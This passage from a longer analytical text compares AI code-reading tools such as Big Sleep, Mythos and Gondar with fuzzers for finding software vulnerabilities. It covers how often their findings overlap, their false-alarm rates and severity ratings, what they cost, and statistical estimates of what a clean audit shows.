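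Groß warns that comparing reports tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that when developers quickly fix a bug Fuzzilli reported, Big Sleep can't find it later, even if it otherwise would have. Project Zero therefore also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to estimate how many both approaches could find. The estimated overlap was roughly 60%.

Experiments on known bugs can also be wrong in the other direction. Details of old V8 bugs are often public, so a language model may have seen them in training. A fuzzer can get accidental help too, as AFL++ did in the libwebp test. The true overlap could lie between the two estimates or somewhat outside them. Even at 60% overlap, two in five vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two approaches, and Groß recommends that software makers use both.

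A low overlap doesn't prove that AI readers and fuzzers find different kinds of bug. If a program contains many bugs and each search finds only a few, two searches with the same method will also find different ones. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test by the company Echo that shows how large this effect can be. Echo had three language models (GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI) search the same version of three widely used open-source projects, with the same instructions and the same checks on their findings.

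The three models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and faults that no input could reach, which left 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 appeared in only one model's list, 20 in two and one in all three. More than one model found about 17% of the issues, which is less than the overlap between Big Sleep and Fuzzilli.

Echo calls these "potential" issues, and some may be false alarms that got past its checks. Different models seldom report the same false alarm, so any that remained would lower the overlap. Fuzzers' findings overlap far more. On the Magma benchmark, all 13 fuzzers triggered the same quarter of the bugs that at least one of them triggered. Part of the difference comes from Magma's design, which gave each fuzzer many long runs. Still, a second language model probably adds more to an audit than a second fuzzer does.

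The V8 overlap would be easier to interpret if it could be compared with the overlap between two separate six-month runs of Big Sleep. If those two runs shared only 30% of their bugs, a 25% overlap between Big Sleep and Fuzzilli would be weak evidence that reading and fuzzing find different bugs.

The configuration problems are better evidence that AI readers and fuzzers find different kinds of things. Of Big Sleep's 441 reports, 346 were not vulnerabilities, compared with 138 of Fuzzilli's 316. A fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs would not normally check whether an unsafe setting is actually off, but someone reviewing a change to the settings code naturally would.

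### Firefox after years of fuzzing

Mozilla's results for its browser look much more one-sided. LWN's *Firefox*, a news item quoting Mozilla's announcement, reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla said the best human researchers find what fuzzers can't "largely by reasoning through the source code", which is slow and which few people can do. In Mozilla's experience, the model was as capable as these researchers, and there was no category or complexity of vulnerability that it had seen people find and the model could not.

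Mozilla had fuzzed Firefox for many years before the model searched it, so the 271 bugs the model found are strong evidence that fuzzing had missed many. They are weaker evidence that reading is the better method, because developers had already fixed the bugs that fuzzing found easily, and the model's count excludes any of those it would also have found. If the model had searched Firefox first, a fuzzer might then have found many bugs that the model had missed.

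The number also isn't comparable to Big Sleep's 45, because Mythos Preview could find mistakes that had built up over many years, while Big Sleep reviewed each day's changes to one component of Chrome. A second search of Firefox with Mythos Preview would presumably find fewer bugs.

Mozilla's remark is about categories of bugs, not individual bugs. So it could be true even if a model misses many of the bugs of each kind that people find.

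### Twenty-one logic bugs

A crash can confirm most of the vulnerabilities found in V8, but it can't confirm a logic error. Anthropic tested four ways of using a language model to find logic errors and concluded that the simplest worked best. According to Pogorelec, the test used 21 bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in SQLite, eight in the PNG library image-png, and four in compression libraries (three in zstd and one in Brotli).

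The researchers gave the model the source code from before each fix. In each run, the model submitted up to 1,000 inputs chosen to expose the bug. After the run, a grader ran every input on the program with and without the fix. If the return value or the output differed, the model had rediscovered the bug. This is differential testing, with the repaired program as the second version. The model couldn't use the comparison as an oracle, because it had no access to the repaired program or the grader's results during the run.

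Each method had three runs per bug and counted as successful if any run succeeded. The researchers ran every test twice, once "blind", with only the source code, and once "informed", with a statement of the invariant the bug breaks.

| Method, with Claude Mythos 5 | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
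| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 of 21 | 2 confirmed by the engine, out of 13 that the model noticed by reading |

An informal correctness proof is an argument in words that a piece of code always obeys a rule. If one step of the argument doesn't hold, there may be a bug at that point. A proof needs a precise claim to prove, which probably explains why this method gained the most from the invariants.

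In the blind test, the fuzzers couldn't identify wrong answers, so they may well have triggered some of the bugs without detecting them, and they couldn't have submitted every input they ran.

The informed result is more surprising, because fuzzing found only one of these 21 bugs even when it had the right rule to check. An assertion would let an ordinary fuzzer find the bug in `crates_needed` within seconds, since that bug appears on almost any order. Bugs that last in SQLite probably need an unusual query, so a fuzzer has trouble triggering them as well as noticing them. Random changes to SQL or to compressed data also tend to produce input that the program rejects immediately. Some of the invariants may be hard to write as assertions too. For example, a program that checks whether a query returns the right rows would need its own way of finding those rows.

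In the symbolic execution trial, the model noticed 13 bugs while reading the code, and the engine confirmed two. Rejecting every suspicion the engine couldn't confirm would have meant missing 11 real bugs. Symbolic execution did far better in the SAILOR project, which looked for memory bugs that AddressSanitizer can verify.

The informed scores probably exaggerate how much written specifications would help. The researchers gave the model exactly the rule that the program broke, so it did not have to work out which rule to check. A real specification for SQLite would contain a huge number of rules, nearly all of which the program obeys.

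Luck could have inflated the reading scores. The researchers assumed that a successful input meant the model had reasoned correctly about the invariant. But if one ordinary input in 1,000 triggers a bug, a model that submitted 3,000 over its three runs would have a 95% chance of triggering it without suspecting it was there. Lucky hits were probably rare, though, because the fuzzing trials also had three runs per bug and scored zero in the blind setting.

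With only 21 bugs, the difference between 11 and 8 could easily be due to chance. Even a method that finds about one such bug in eight could score zero.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice between review and proofs. When Anthropic tried blind code review with nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2, about a year newer than Opus 4.5, found 15. Comparisons between fuzzers and language models therefore go out of date quickly.

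A newer model may also have seen more of these bugs in its training data, since the reports and fixes are public. To check, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it any source code. This test can reveal that a model has memorised a bug report, but a model that can't describe a bug from memory might still recognise the faulty code when shown it.

Memorisation can't explain the undisclosed bugs that the researchers found in a separate round of testing. These were in macOS, the Rust compiler, Caliptra (an open-source security component for computer chips) and the verifier for Linux's eBPF feature. The kernel fuzzer Syzkaller had found no crashes in that verifier.

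All 21 bugs belong to the class that fuzzers handle worst, so a fuzzer's score of zero here doesn't show how well it finds memory bugs. Fuzzers did much better on Magma, where memory errors dominate. Which method finds more bugs can depend largely on the mix of bugs in the benchmark.

### Fifty-four Java vulnerabilities

Language models can also work inside a fuzzer. According to Google, Chrome's security team started using them in 2023 to improve the coverage and speed of its fuzzers, and a year later began giving the models specialised tools for finding vulnerabilities. In *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents add to a fuzzer, using 54 vulnerabilities in 22 Java projects.

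Java checks every array access, so the memory errors that dominate C programs are rare. Many Java vulnerabilities instead involve a *sink*, a place where the program does something sensitive, such as running a system command or opening a file, and an outsider's input may decide which command or file. Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java built on libFuzzer, has sanitizers that watch these sinks and report when an input gains this control. Every bug here had an oracle, unlike in the logic benchmark.

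The researchers first ran Jazzer alone. For each of 53 harnesses, they used 50 processors for 24 hours, more than seven years of processor time in total. The results separate two of the four conditions for catching a bug:

| Result with Jazzer alone | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached the sink | 25 | 46.3% |
| Reached the sink but never triggered the vulnerability | 21 | 38.9% |
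| Triggered the vulnerability | 8 | 14.8% |

In 18 of the 21 cases in the middle row, the input had to satisfy complicated conditions that depend on what the code means, such as being a well-formed document that describes objects of the right types. In two other cases, the required value was too long for the fuzzer's value profile to build up step by step. In the last case, the sink had no value profile.

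More computing power didn't trigger more vulnerabilities. *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, by Team Atlanta, which built the system, compares the large run with one that used three processors for 12 hours per target. Both runs triggered eight vulnerabilities. By Böhme and Falk's rule that each new bug takes twice as many machines, the large run should have found about four more, since it used 17 times as many processors. It reached three more sinks but triggered nothing at any of them. Half of the targets had reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes.

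One example in the benchmark comes from a competition whose organisers planted a back door in the automation server Jenkins. The back door runs a command only if a request contains a secret phrase. It checks the phrase by comparing hashes, which are numbers that nobody can work backwards from to recover the phrase. Neither a fuzzer's mutations nor a constraint solver can get past that check, but a reader can copy the phrase from the source code, where the program computes the hash to compare against.

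### How the agents and the fuzzer divided the work

Gondar, the system that Fleischer and colleagues built around Jazzer, uses agents for both of Jazzer's failures:

1. CodeQL's database of sensitive functions supplies thousands of candidate sinks. Ordinary program analysis and a language model reduce these to a few hundred, and keep over 96% of the ones that are really vulnerable.
2. One agent reads the code on the way to each sink and writes inputs that should reach it.
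3. Another agent starts from inputs that have reached a sink, checks what the program did with them, and changes them until a sanitizer reports a problem.
4. Jazzer runs the whole time. It mutates everything that the agents produce, including their failed attempts, and passes any input that reaches a sink to the second agent.

In its best configuration, Gondar reached 46 of the 54 sinks and triggered 41 of the vulnerabilities. In one configuration, removing the agent that looks for a path to the sink cut the number of sinks reached from 42 to 29. Removing the agent that tries to trigger the fault cut the number of vulnerabilities triggered from 37 to 18.

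The agents and the fuzzer together found seven vulnerabilities that neither found alone. One was in Apache ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The flaw lets a malicious archive place files outside the folder where a program unpacks it. The agent understood the flaw and produced archives that were almost right, and the fuzzer, Jazzer, mutated them until one triggered the sanitizer. Coverage alone can't solve the problem of near misses. The combination can, because the agent supplies an input only a few changes away from triggering the bug and a fuzzer is very good at finding those changes.

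Team Atlanta also reports the costs, from which the cost per vulnerability follows:

| | Triggered, out of 54 | Total cost | Cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer alone, large run | 8 | $3,264 | $408 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 | $74 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 | 35 | $392 | $11 |
| Gondar with GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 | $7 |

The figure of $408 per vulnerability overstates the cost of fuzzing, because the small run found the same eight vulnerabilities with about a thirtieth of the processor time. If cost falls in proportion, the small run cost about $100 in total, or $12 per vulnerability, which is about the same as Gondar with GLM-5. Fuzzing is a cheap way to find the easy bugs, but no affordable amount of it would have found the others in this benchmark.

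Several choices in the design favoured Gondar. Only 19 of the 54 vulnerabilities came from real vulnerability reports. Another 20 came from the competition for which the team had built an early version of Gondar, and the researchers planted the other 15, based on real patterns. All 54 are the type of bug that Gondar's agents look for. Jazzer ran with its default settings and started without seeds (example input files) for projects that OSS-Fuzz didn't already cover, so good seeds might have narrowed the gap. The models' training data may also have included the public vulnerability reports. The team is restricting access to the benchmark to keep it out of future models' training data.

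The combination may also have missed bugs that the fuzzer found alone. Team Atlanta reports that Gondar triggered 35 of the 46 vulnerabilities that Jazzer missed. If that figure belongs to the configuration that triggered 41 in total, Gondar missed two of the eight that Jazzer found by itself, even though Gondar includes Jazzer. Random variation between runs could explain this.

Most of the models in these tests were from 2025. Scores on the 21 logic bugs rose fast, so current models would probably do better and might need the fuzzer less.

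### The AI Cyber Challenge

The 20 vulnerabilities came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built systems that find and repair bugs without human help. Team Atlanta won the final in 2025. During the competition, its early version of Gondar found seven planted vulnerabilities in Java projects and three that nobody had known about, one of them in PDFBox, a library for PDF files.

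That victory doesn't show which method is better, because the winning system used both. An experiment from before the final separates them more clearly. Google (2024) used the fuzzer AFL to search for the sample bug the organisers had planted in the Linux kernel. Even after hours, AFL could not easily find the bug unless its seeds were already close to an input that triggered it. The input format was complicated and each run was slow. Google's engineers suggested asking a language model to read the harness and write better seeds, or a script that generates them. Gondar's agents later did something similar.

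*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, a system that reverses the roles. An agent reads the program and writes its invariants into the code as assertions. A fuzzer such as libFuzzer or Jazzer then searches for inputs that violate the assertions, and builds on inputs that come closer to doing so. On bugs from the AI Cyber Challenge and from OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, Code-Augur found between 34% and 370% more than other agent-based systems, including Atlantis, Team Atlanta's winning entry in the challenge.

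Guidance may explain why this result differs from Anthropic's test, where fuzzing found one of 21 bugs even with the correct invariant. An ordinary assertion gives a fuzzer no signal until it fails, while Code-Augur favors inputs that come closer to making an assertion fail. Tracking FFmpeg's slice counter would have given a fuzzer similar guidance.

The bugs also differ. The ones in Code-Augur's test came from a security competition and a vulnerability database, and many of them probably cause failures that a sanitizer can detect. Anthropic chose its 21 bugs because they don't cause such failures. Running Code-Augur on those 21 bugs would show how much of the difference in results comes from the guidance.

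## What do AI code readers miss, and how often are they wrong?

An AI auditor is wrong when it reports a bug that doesn't exist or misses a real one. False alarms are easier to count because someone can check each report, whereas a missed bug has no report to check.

### Checking a report by running it

An AI auditor reading the packing line's parser might report that line 3 reads one byte past the end of a long message, and supply a 6,000-byte message as proof. A reviewer who has never seen the scale can check this by running the message under AddressSanitizer. If the sanitizer stops the program at line 3, the bad read happened. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real. By April 2026, their FFmpeg search with Mythos Preview had also produced no false alarms.

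The same auditor might report that `cancel_order` lets customer 7 cancel customer 12's order, and include a test in which that happens. The test shows what the function does, but customer 7 could be an account that the sales office uses to cancel orders for people who phone in. The reviewer has to ask the company, because no sanitizer can detect whether the cancellation is allowed. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they lose their near-perfect check when the model reports a logic error.

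Even a crash can mislead if the test calls an internal function with values that no real input could produce, as some of SAILOR's tests may have done.

Adding more AI reviewers is a poor substitute for running the code. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search of OpenSSL in which AI agents reported a padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker learn about an encrypted message from how a program reacts to altered copies of it. All ten agents that reviewed the report, including one from a more capable tier, endorsed it. Then a separate agent that had not seen the earlier discussion compiled OpenSSL, tested it, and found that the flaw did not exist.

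Ten matching verdicts from language models are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Agarwal cites research in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. After the OpenSSL mistake, Agarwal's process required a test for every security report. Across seven projects, the process rejected about 135 of 171 candidates. The reviewers also unanimously dismissed a suspected flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, that turned out to be a real vulnerability.

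### Anthropic's 37,966 candidates

The largest public set of checked reports comes from Anthropic's search of open-source software with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the totals for May. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has checked it.

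| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Not checked by an outside firm | 21,119 | 31,590 |
| Fixed by the developers | 97 | 629 |

Echo, the company that compared three models' findings, objects that the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample, so the 90.8% may describe only the best candidates. Anthropic's own figures support this. In May, the model had rated 27% of the candidates as high or critical in severity. Anthropic reported that reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those, so they made up nearly all of the 1,900. Reviewers had assessed few of the other 73%.

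The share of checked candidates that were real has risen since May. Of the 4,476 that reviewers checked between May and November, 4,283 (95.7%) were real. If the reviewers had started with the best candidates and worked downwards, the share should have fallen, so the rise is mildly reassuring about the unchecked ones. But the models also added about 15,000 new candidates in that time, and the reviewers may have picked the best of those too. If every unchecked candidate were a false alarm, 16% of the total would still be real. The true share is probably far higher, but these figures can't show how much.

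The 94.2% is also weak evidence about logic errors. Roughly two thirds of the CVE entries (public vulnerability records) that Anthropic lists are memory errors, which a crash can confirm. The totals don't include a separate rate for the rest.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the rate counts bugs as real even if somebody had already reported them or the developers are unlikely to fix them, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questioned the rate because the public ledger contained 202 fixed findings and 247 that were withdrawn or duplicates. But a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily wrong, since Anthropic also withdraws entries that duplicate a known issue or are replaced by a new entry after an edit. Duplicates are still a problem, and in November Anthropic lowered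 its count of reported bugs after discovering that many were the same as others it had found.

Other searches have had much worse results. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested detectors based on language models alongside traditional analysis tools. Of the 621 reports that researchers checked by hand, 424 (68%) were false alarms. According to Agarwal, curl closed its bug bounty, which paid for vulnerability reports, after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of valid reports below 5%. The people sending those submissions had little reason to check them first. Anthropic's candidates come from stronger models that filter their own reports and can run the code.

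### Real bugs with inflated ratings

An AI code reader can find a real bug and still misjudge its severity. Among findings rated by both Claude and the software's developers, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the developers rated 51.3% that way. Help Net Security examined 27 findings with CVE entries and found that Claude had overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one. In one case, Claude rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running jobs, as critical. The developers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

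These results seem to conflict with an earlier figure from Carlini and colleagues, whose hired experts gave the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Developers know well how people install and use their programs, while the experts probably knew little more about this than the model did. But developers may also play down flaws in their own work, so the truth could lie between the two.

The Echo comparison shows the same tendency with three models. Smith (2026) reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that the models labelled 55 findings high or critical. When Echo tried to exploit them, 31 kept the label, 11 did much less damage than claimed, and 13 didn't work at all. One of the models, GLM-5.3, wrote the test exploits for all three models' findings, so some of the 13 may be real bugs that it failed to exploit.

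### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes what AI auditors found in one of the most heavily checked programs in the world. Curl has 176,000 lines of C code, which developers had fuzzed for years and constantly checked with static analysers. In the preceding eight to ten months, three AI tools (AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security) had also led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, probably including a dozen or more for published vulnerabilities.

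In May 2026, somebody with access to Mythos ran it on curl and sent Stenberg the report, which listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team concluded that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was a bug but not a vulnerability.

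According to the report's notes on method, the model's agents confirmed each finding by rereading the source code, whereas Anthropic's usual procedure is to have the model run the program to test suspected bugs. Running curl would probably not have prevented the three false alarms, though, because the behaviour the model reported was real, and it was wrong about whether the developers considered that behaviour acceptable.

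The report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, and almost none were false alarms. Most of the model's findings were therefore correct, even though most of its claimed vulnerabilities were not. Someone who pays only for vulnerabilities would judge it much more harshly than someone who wants better code.

Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was any better at finding problems than earlier AI tools, and called the excitement about it primarily marketing. But he considers AI analysers significantly better at finding mistakes than any traditional ones, and notes that the first AI tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones, than Mythos, which had to search what they left behind. Mythos may also have missed some bugs, since researchers reported more suspected problems while Stenberg was drafting the article.

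### A bug in a file and a bug in a function

Several companies have tested whether other models could find the bugs that made Mythos Preview famous. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) used the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug, in which one number counts as both too low and too high. Semgrep gave each model either the whole file or only the faulty function, eight times each:

| | Whole file: named the right function as the main problem | Function only: explained at least two of the bug's three parts |
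|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Opus 4.6 could explain most of the bug when it looked in the right place, but it always focused on something else in the file first. Complete explanations were rare even with the function in view, and Opus 4.6 gave one. A real search is harder than either test because the auditor has to choose among all the files in an operating system.

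Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Opus 4.6 found the same OpenBSD bug in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 failed all three times. The two results for Opus 4.6 may differ because of how much code the model examined at once. Vidoc had the model divide the file into short pieces and started a separate agent on each. On FFmpeg's slice bug, both models got only partway, even though Vidoc had told them which file to search.

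*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort) describes a test in which the company AISLE gave eight small, cheap models a single function from the FreeBSD operating system. All eight found its 17-year-old bug, which lets the code copy up to 400 bytes into a space with room for 96. After a reader's comment, Fort also gave six of the models the corrected function, three times each. These six had reported the bug in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but they also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected one.

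A model that reports a bug in every faulty function and in two thirds of the sound ones gives very little information. If one function in 1,000 were faulty, the model would flag about 667 functions to catch one bug. This estimate is pessimistic because recently repaired functions look more suspicious than ordinary code. Still, a model's success when shown the faulty function is weak evidence that it can search a codebase for bugs.

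All three companies sell tools for finding bugs, and each drew a conclusion that suits its business. Their results are useful leads, but none tested whether a public model could find the OpenBSD bug when given the whole operating system and a thousand runs. That test would come closest to a fair comparison with Mythos Preview.

### Different runs find different bugs

The same model can report different findings each time it searches the same code. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), GPT-5 mini judged the same candidates ten times as part of a system that uses past security fixes to look for similar bugs. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together, the runs reported 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. On average, three runs combined reported about 76% of the total, and five reported about 86%.

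Repeating a search therefore finds more bugs, but it may also add false alarms. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran several models five times on the same JavaScript code and compared their findings with those of Snyk's own static analyser. Of the findings that matched the analyser's, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 others, 14% appeared in all five and half appeared just once.

An auditor who kept only the repeated findings could lose subtle bugs along with the false alarms. The matching findings are bugs that a static analyser can also detect, so they may be the easy ones. Some of the others may be real bugs that the analyser missed.

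Results also vary from scan to scan with stronger models and in other languages. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that no model gave consistent results over three scans, although Gemini came close.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) used a real program that passes requests to language models to compare 24 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The program's vulnerabilities were not public at the time, so the models could not have memorised reports about them. Together, the searches found 265 distinct confirmed flaws. The best combination found 60.4% of these over two runs, and 14.3% turned up with only one model. The list of 265 flaws is incomplete because every search began with the same simple filter, which chose about 150 files to examine.

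For each model, Galea Curmi and Wilde also measured the overlap between its two runs, as a share of everything that either run found. It ranged from 35% to 83%. Big Sleep's and Fuzzilli's reports on Chrome's JavaScript engine overlapped by 25%, less than any model's two runs did, which suggests that reading and fuzzing find different bugs. The 60% overlap in Project Zero's experiments is well inside the range. The code was very different, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

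Echo ran each of its three models only once per project, so some of their disagreement was probably ordinary variation between runs. Smith describes a flaw that only Mythos 5.1 found, in which a bad input to a popular JavaScript package for making archives can crash the whole program. GPT-5.6 Sol read that part of the code while looking for a different kind of attack. GLM-5.3 never opened it, but might have in a second run.

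Galea Curmi and Wilde tested whether models find more flaws when given a detailed prompt and a map of which functions call which, instead of a minimal prompt. The number of flaws found, weighted by severity, rose by 86% for a small model and 36% for a mid-sized one. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models tested, it rose by 2%, which is within the variation between runs.

### Rules that a proof caught

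Strong models miss some bugs even when they read exactly the right document. Category Labs, which works on the blockchain Monad, verifies Monad's riskiest parts with formal proofs that a computer checks step by step. Monad accepts a transaction before it has computed the sender's current balance, because it is still processing the previous blocks. It reserves 10 units of each account's money so that the sender can pay the fee later.

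An early version of the design checked this reserve only for the sender of each transaction. But an account can authorise a program to act on its behalf. Suppose Alice has authorised such a program, and Bob sends a transaction that makes it move all her money elsewhere. Monad checks Bob's reserve, which is sufficient. If Monad has already accepted a transaction from Alice, she can no longer pay its fee, and the blockchain halts.

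Category Labs found the mistake while trying to prove that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. In June 2026, it gave the same design document to Claude Opus 4.8, which missed that mistake but found another, arguably subtler one.

Proofs can also miss bugs. Category Labs had proved the design correct, but a later bug in the program crashed one computer on the test network. A recently added feature had changed how the program read balances, and the feature's developers had not made this clear to the rest of the team. A proof about the code itself would have exposed the error, but nobody had written one yet.

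Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find that error from the code and the design document. Category Labs then gave it a formal statement of what the function should do. The model produced a bogus proof when asked to sketch one, but found the bug when asked to look for a counterexample instead. In other work, the company has seen models spend days trying to prove a false statement, then find a counterexample immediately when told to look for one.

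The company acknowledges that its sample is too small for firm conclusions, and it has an interest in showing that its proofs are worth the effort. Anthropic has also released stronger models since. In another of the company's trials, Opus 4.6 found a bug only when it attempted a proof. Three months later, Opus 4.8 found the same bug without attempting a proof, though earlier discussions of the bug might have been in the newer model's training data.

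### What a search costs

The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total, or less than $20 per run on average. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but that figure understates the cost of finding it, because no one could have known in advance which run would succeed.

It isn't certain that the same $20,000 would find the bug again. If each run had one chance in 1,000, a second search of the same size would succeed with probability

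1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. This is a crude model, because different runs started from different files. If the search's several dozen other findings numbered about 40, each cost about $500.

Smith reports that the same Echo search cost about $303 with Mythos 5.1, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that some low-cost models did about as well as the most expensive ones for a tenth of the price.

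None of these figures include the people who check the results. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies this checking as the bottleneck. Between May and November, the outside firms checked about 27 candidates a day. At that rate, checking the remaining 31,590 would take more than three years, even if the models produced no more.

### Bugs that "every fuzzer" missed

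Carlini and colleagues write that FFmpeg's slice bug was "missed by every fuzzer and human who has reviewed the code". As far as anybody knows, that's true, but it would be true of almost any new bug in FFmpeg, because developers had already fixed the ones that fuzzers found, as they had in Firefox. A person reading the code would also find only bugs that every fuzzer had missed.

Stories of AI readers finding bugs that fuzzers missed show that fuzzing leaves gaps. They can't show how AI readers compare with fuzzers, because nobody reports the bugs that a model overlooked and a fuzzer later caught. At curl, Mythos searched after others had finished, and its results looked much less impressive.

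The published examples are also few and unusual. In April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unfixed, so Carlini and colleagues could describe only a few, and they chose ones they considered particularly interesting. The typical find is probably simpler than a bug that depends on a number being both too low and too high.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, tried to go beyond these stories. It found a clear jump in exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack), where Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was not enough to determine how much better the model was at finding flaws.

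The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 major organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and with that much extra searching, older models might have found many of the same bugs. Existing benchmarks couldn't settle the question either, because models had nearly reached the maximum score on some and others measured something else.

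Epoch AI also cited curl as evidence that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, but a single, unusually well-checked project is limited support for that conclusion. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main practical advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. The later figures from Garrity and Help Net Security suggest that Mythos Preview's severity ratings still needed a lot of correction.

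A fairer test of discovery gives an older and a newer model the same code and the same number of attempts. Anthropic later ran roughly that test on 21 logic bugs, and the newer models did much better.

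## What does a clean audit show?

When an audit finds no bugs, the code may have none or the method may have missed them. The more likely the method was to find a bug that was there, the stronger the evidence that the code has none.

### Behaviours that a fuzzer saw only once

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses an analogy from ecology to answer an older argument by Hamlet and Taylor that even a year of fuzzing without finding a vulnerability gives no confidence that none exists. An ecologist who nets insects in a rain forest never catches every species, but the catch contains information about the missing ones. The more species that turn up only once, rather than dozens of times, the more are probably left to find.

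In Böhme's framework each test input is an insect, and its species is whatever the program did with it, such as the path it took or the memory error that AddressSanitizer reported. The Good-Turing estimate then gives the chance that the next input will show something new:

chance of a new behaviour ≈ behaviours seen exactly once ÷ number of inputs

This is because any of the inputs could have come last, and it would have shown a new behaviour only if no other input had shown the same one. The chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is therefore about the share of inputs so far whose behaviour occurred only once.

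If a fuzzer has run a program 10 million times without a crash and has seen 40 paths only once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 40 in 10 million, or 4 in a million. A first crash would also be a new behaviour, so it is no more likely than that. At 500 runs a second, the fuzzer still finds a new path about every eight minutes, so it is too early to stop. If a billion runs had left only five paths seen once, the average wait for a new path would be more than four days.

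A common formula estimates how many paths remain unseen by squaring the number seen exactly once and dividing by double the number seen exactly twice. If 40 paths were seen once and 10 were seen twice, the estimate is 40² ÷ 20 = 80 missing paths, so the fuzzer has found about 93% of the paths it can reach.

Böhme imagines a client who wants the chance of a crash per input to be below one in 100 million. At 500 runs a second, that limit still allows a crash every 2.3 days on average. In 2018, OSS-Fuzz was running about 10 trillion inputs a day for some 50 projects, or roughly 200 billion per project. At that rate, the same limit allows about 2,000 crashing inputs a day for each project.

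The risk figure from a clean audit means little without considering who else might search for bugs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes it as the risk that an attacker finds what the assessor missed, provided the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the assessor. The figure therefore doesn't cover an attacker who reads the code.

### When the estimate is too low

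Good-Turing estimation assumes that every input comes from the same source. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption because it bases new inputs on what earlier ones found. When it saves an input that took a rare path, it mutates that input many times, and many of the copies take the same path. The rare path soon looks common, and the number of paths seen only once falls.

A discovery can also make the next one easier. In LLVM's toy program, the fuzzer is far more likely to hit "HI!" once it has saved an input that begins with "HI", so an average over all earlier runs is out of date. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs that AFL had fuzzed for a total of 8.2 months and found that their errors were reasonably small and shrank as the fuzzer ran longer.

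The estimate has worse problems for the packing line's parser, because it covers only what this fuzzer can generate and this oracle can detect. A fuzzer that never makes a message longer than 4,096 bytes cannot trigger the fault-code bug, so an estimate of zero would be correct but would not rule out the bug. The fragile-item bug occurs on millions of runs but never counts as a new behaviour, because the harness ignores the result. Böhme's guarantee therefore applies only to vulnerabilities that the analysis can detect.

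The empty-tray bug is detectable, and a fuzzer that draws weights at random can reach it. But the parser has so few paths that after 10 million runs the fuzzer has taken each one many times. No path has been seen exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although the true chance of reaching the bug is one in 4.3 billion per run.

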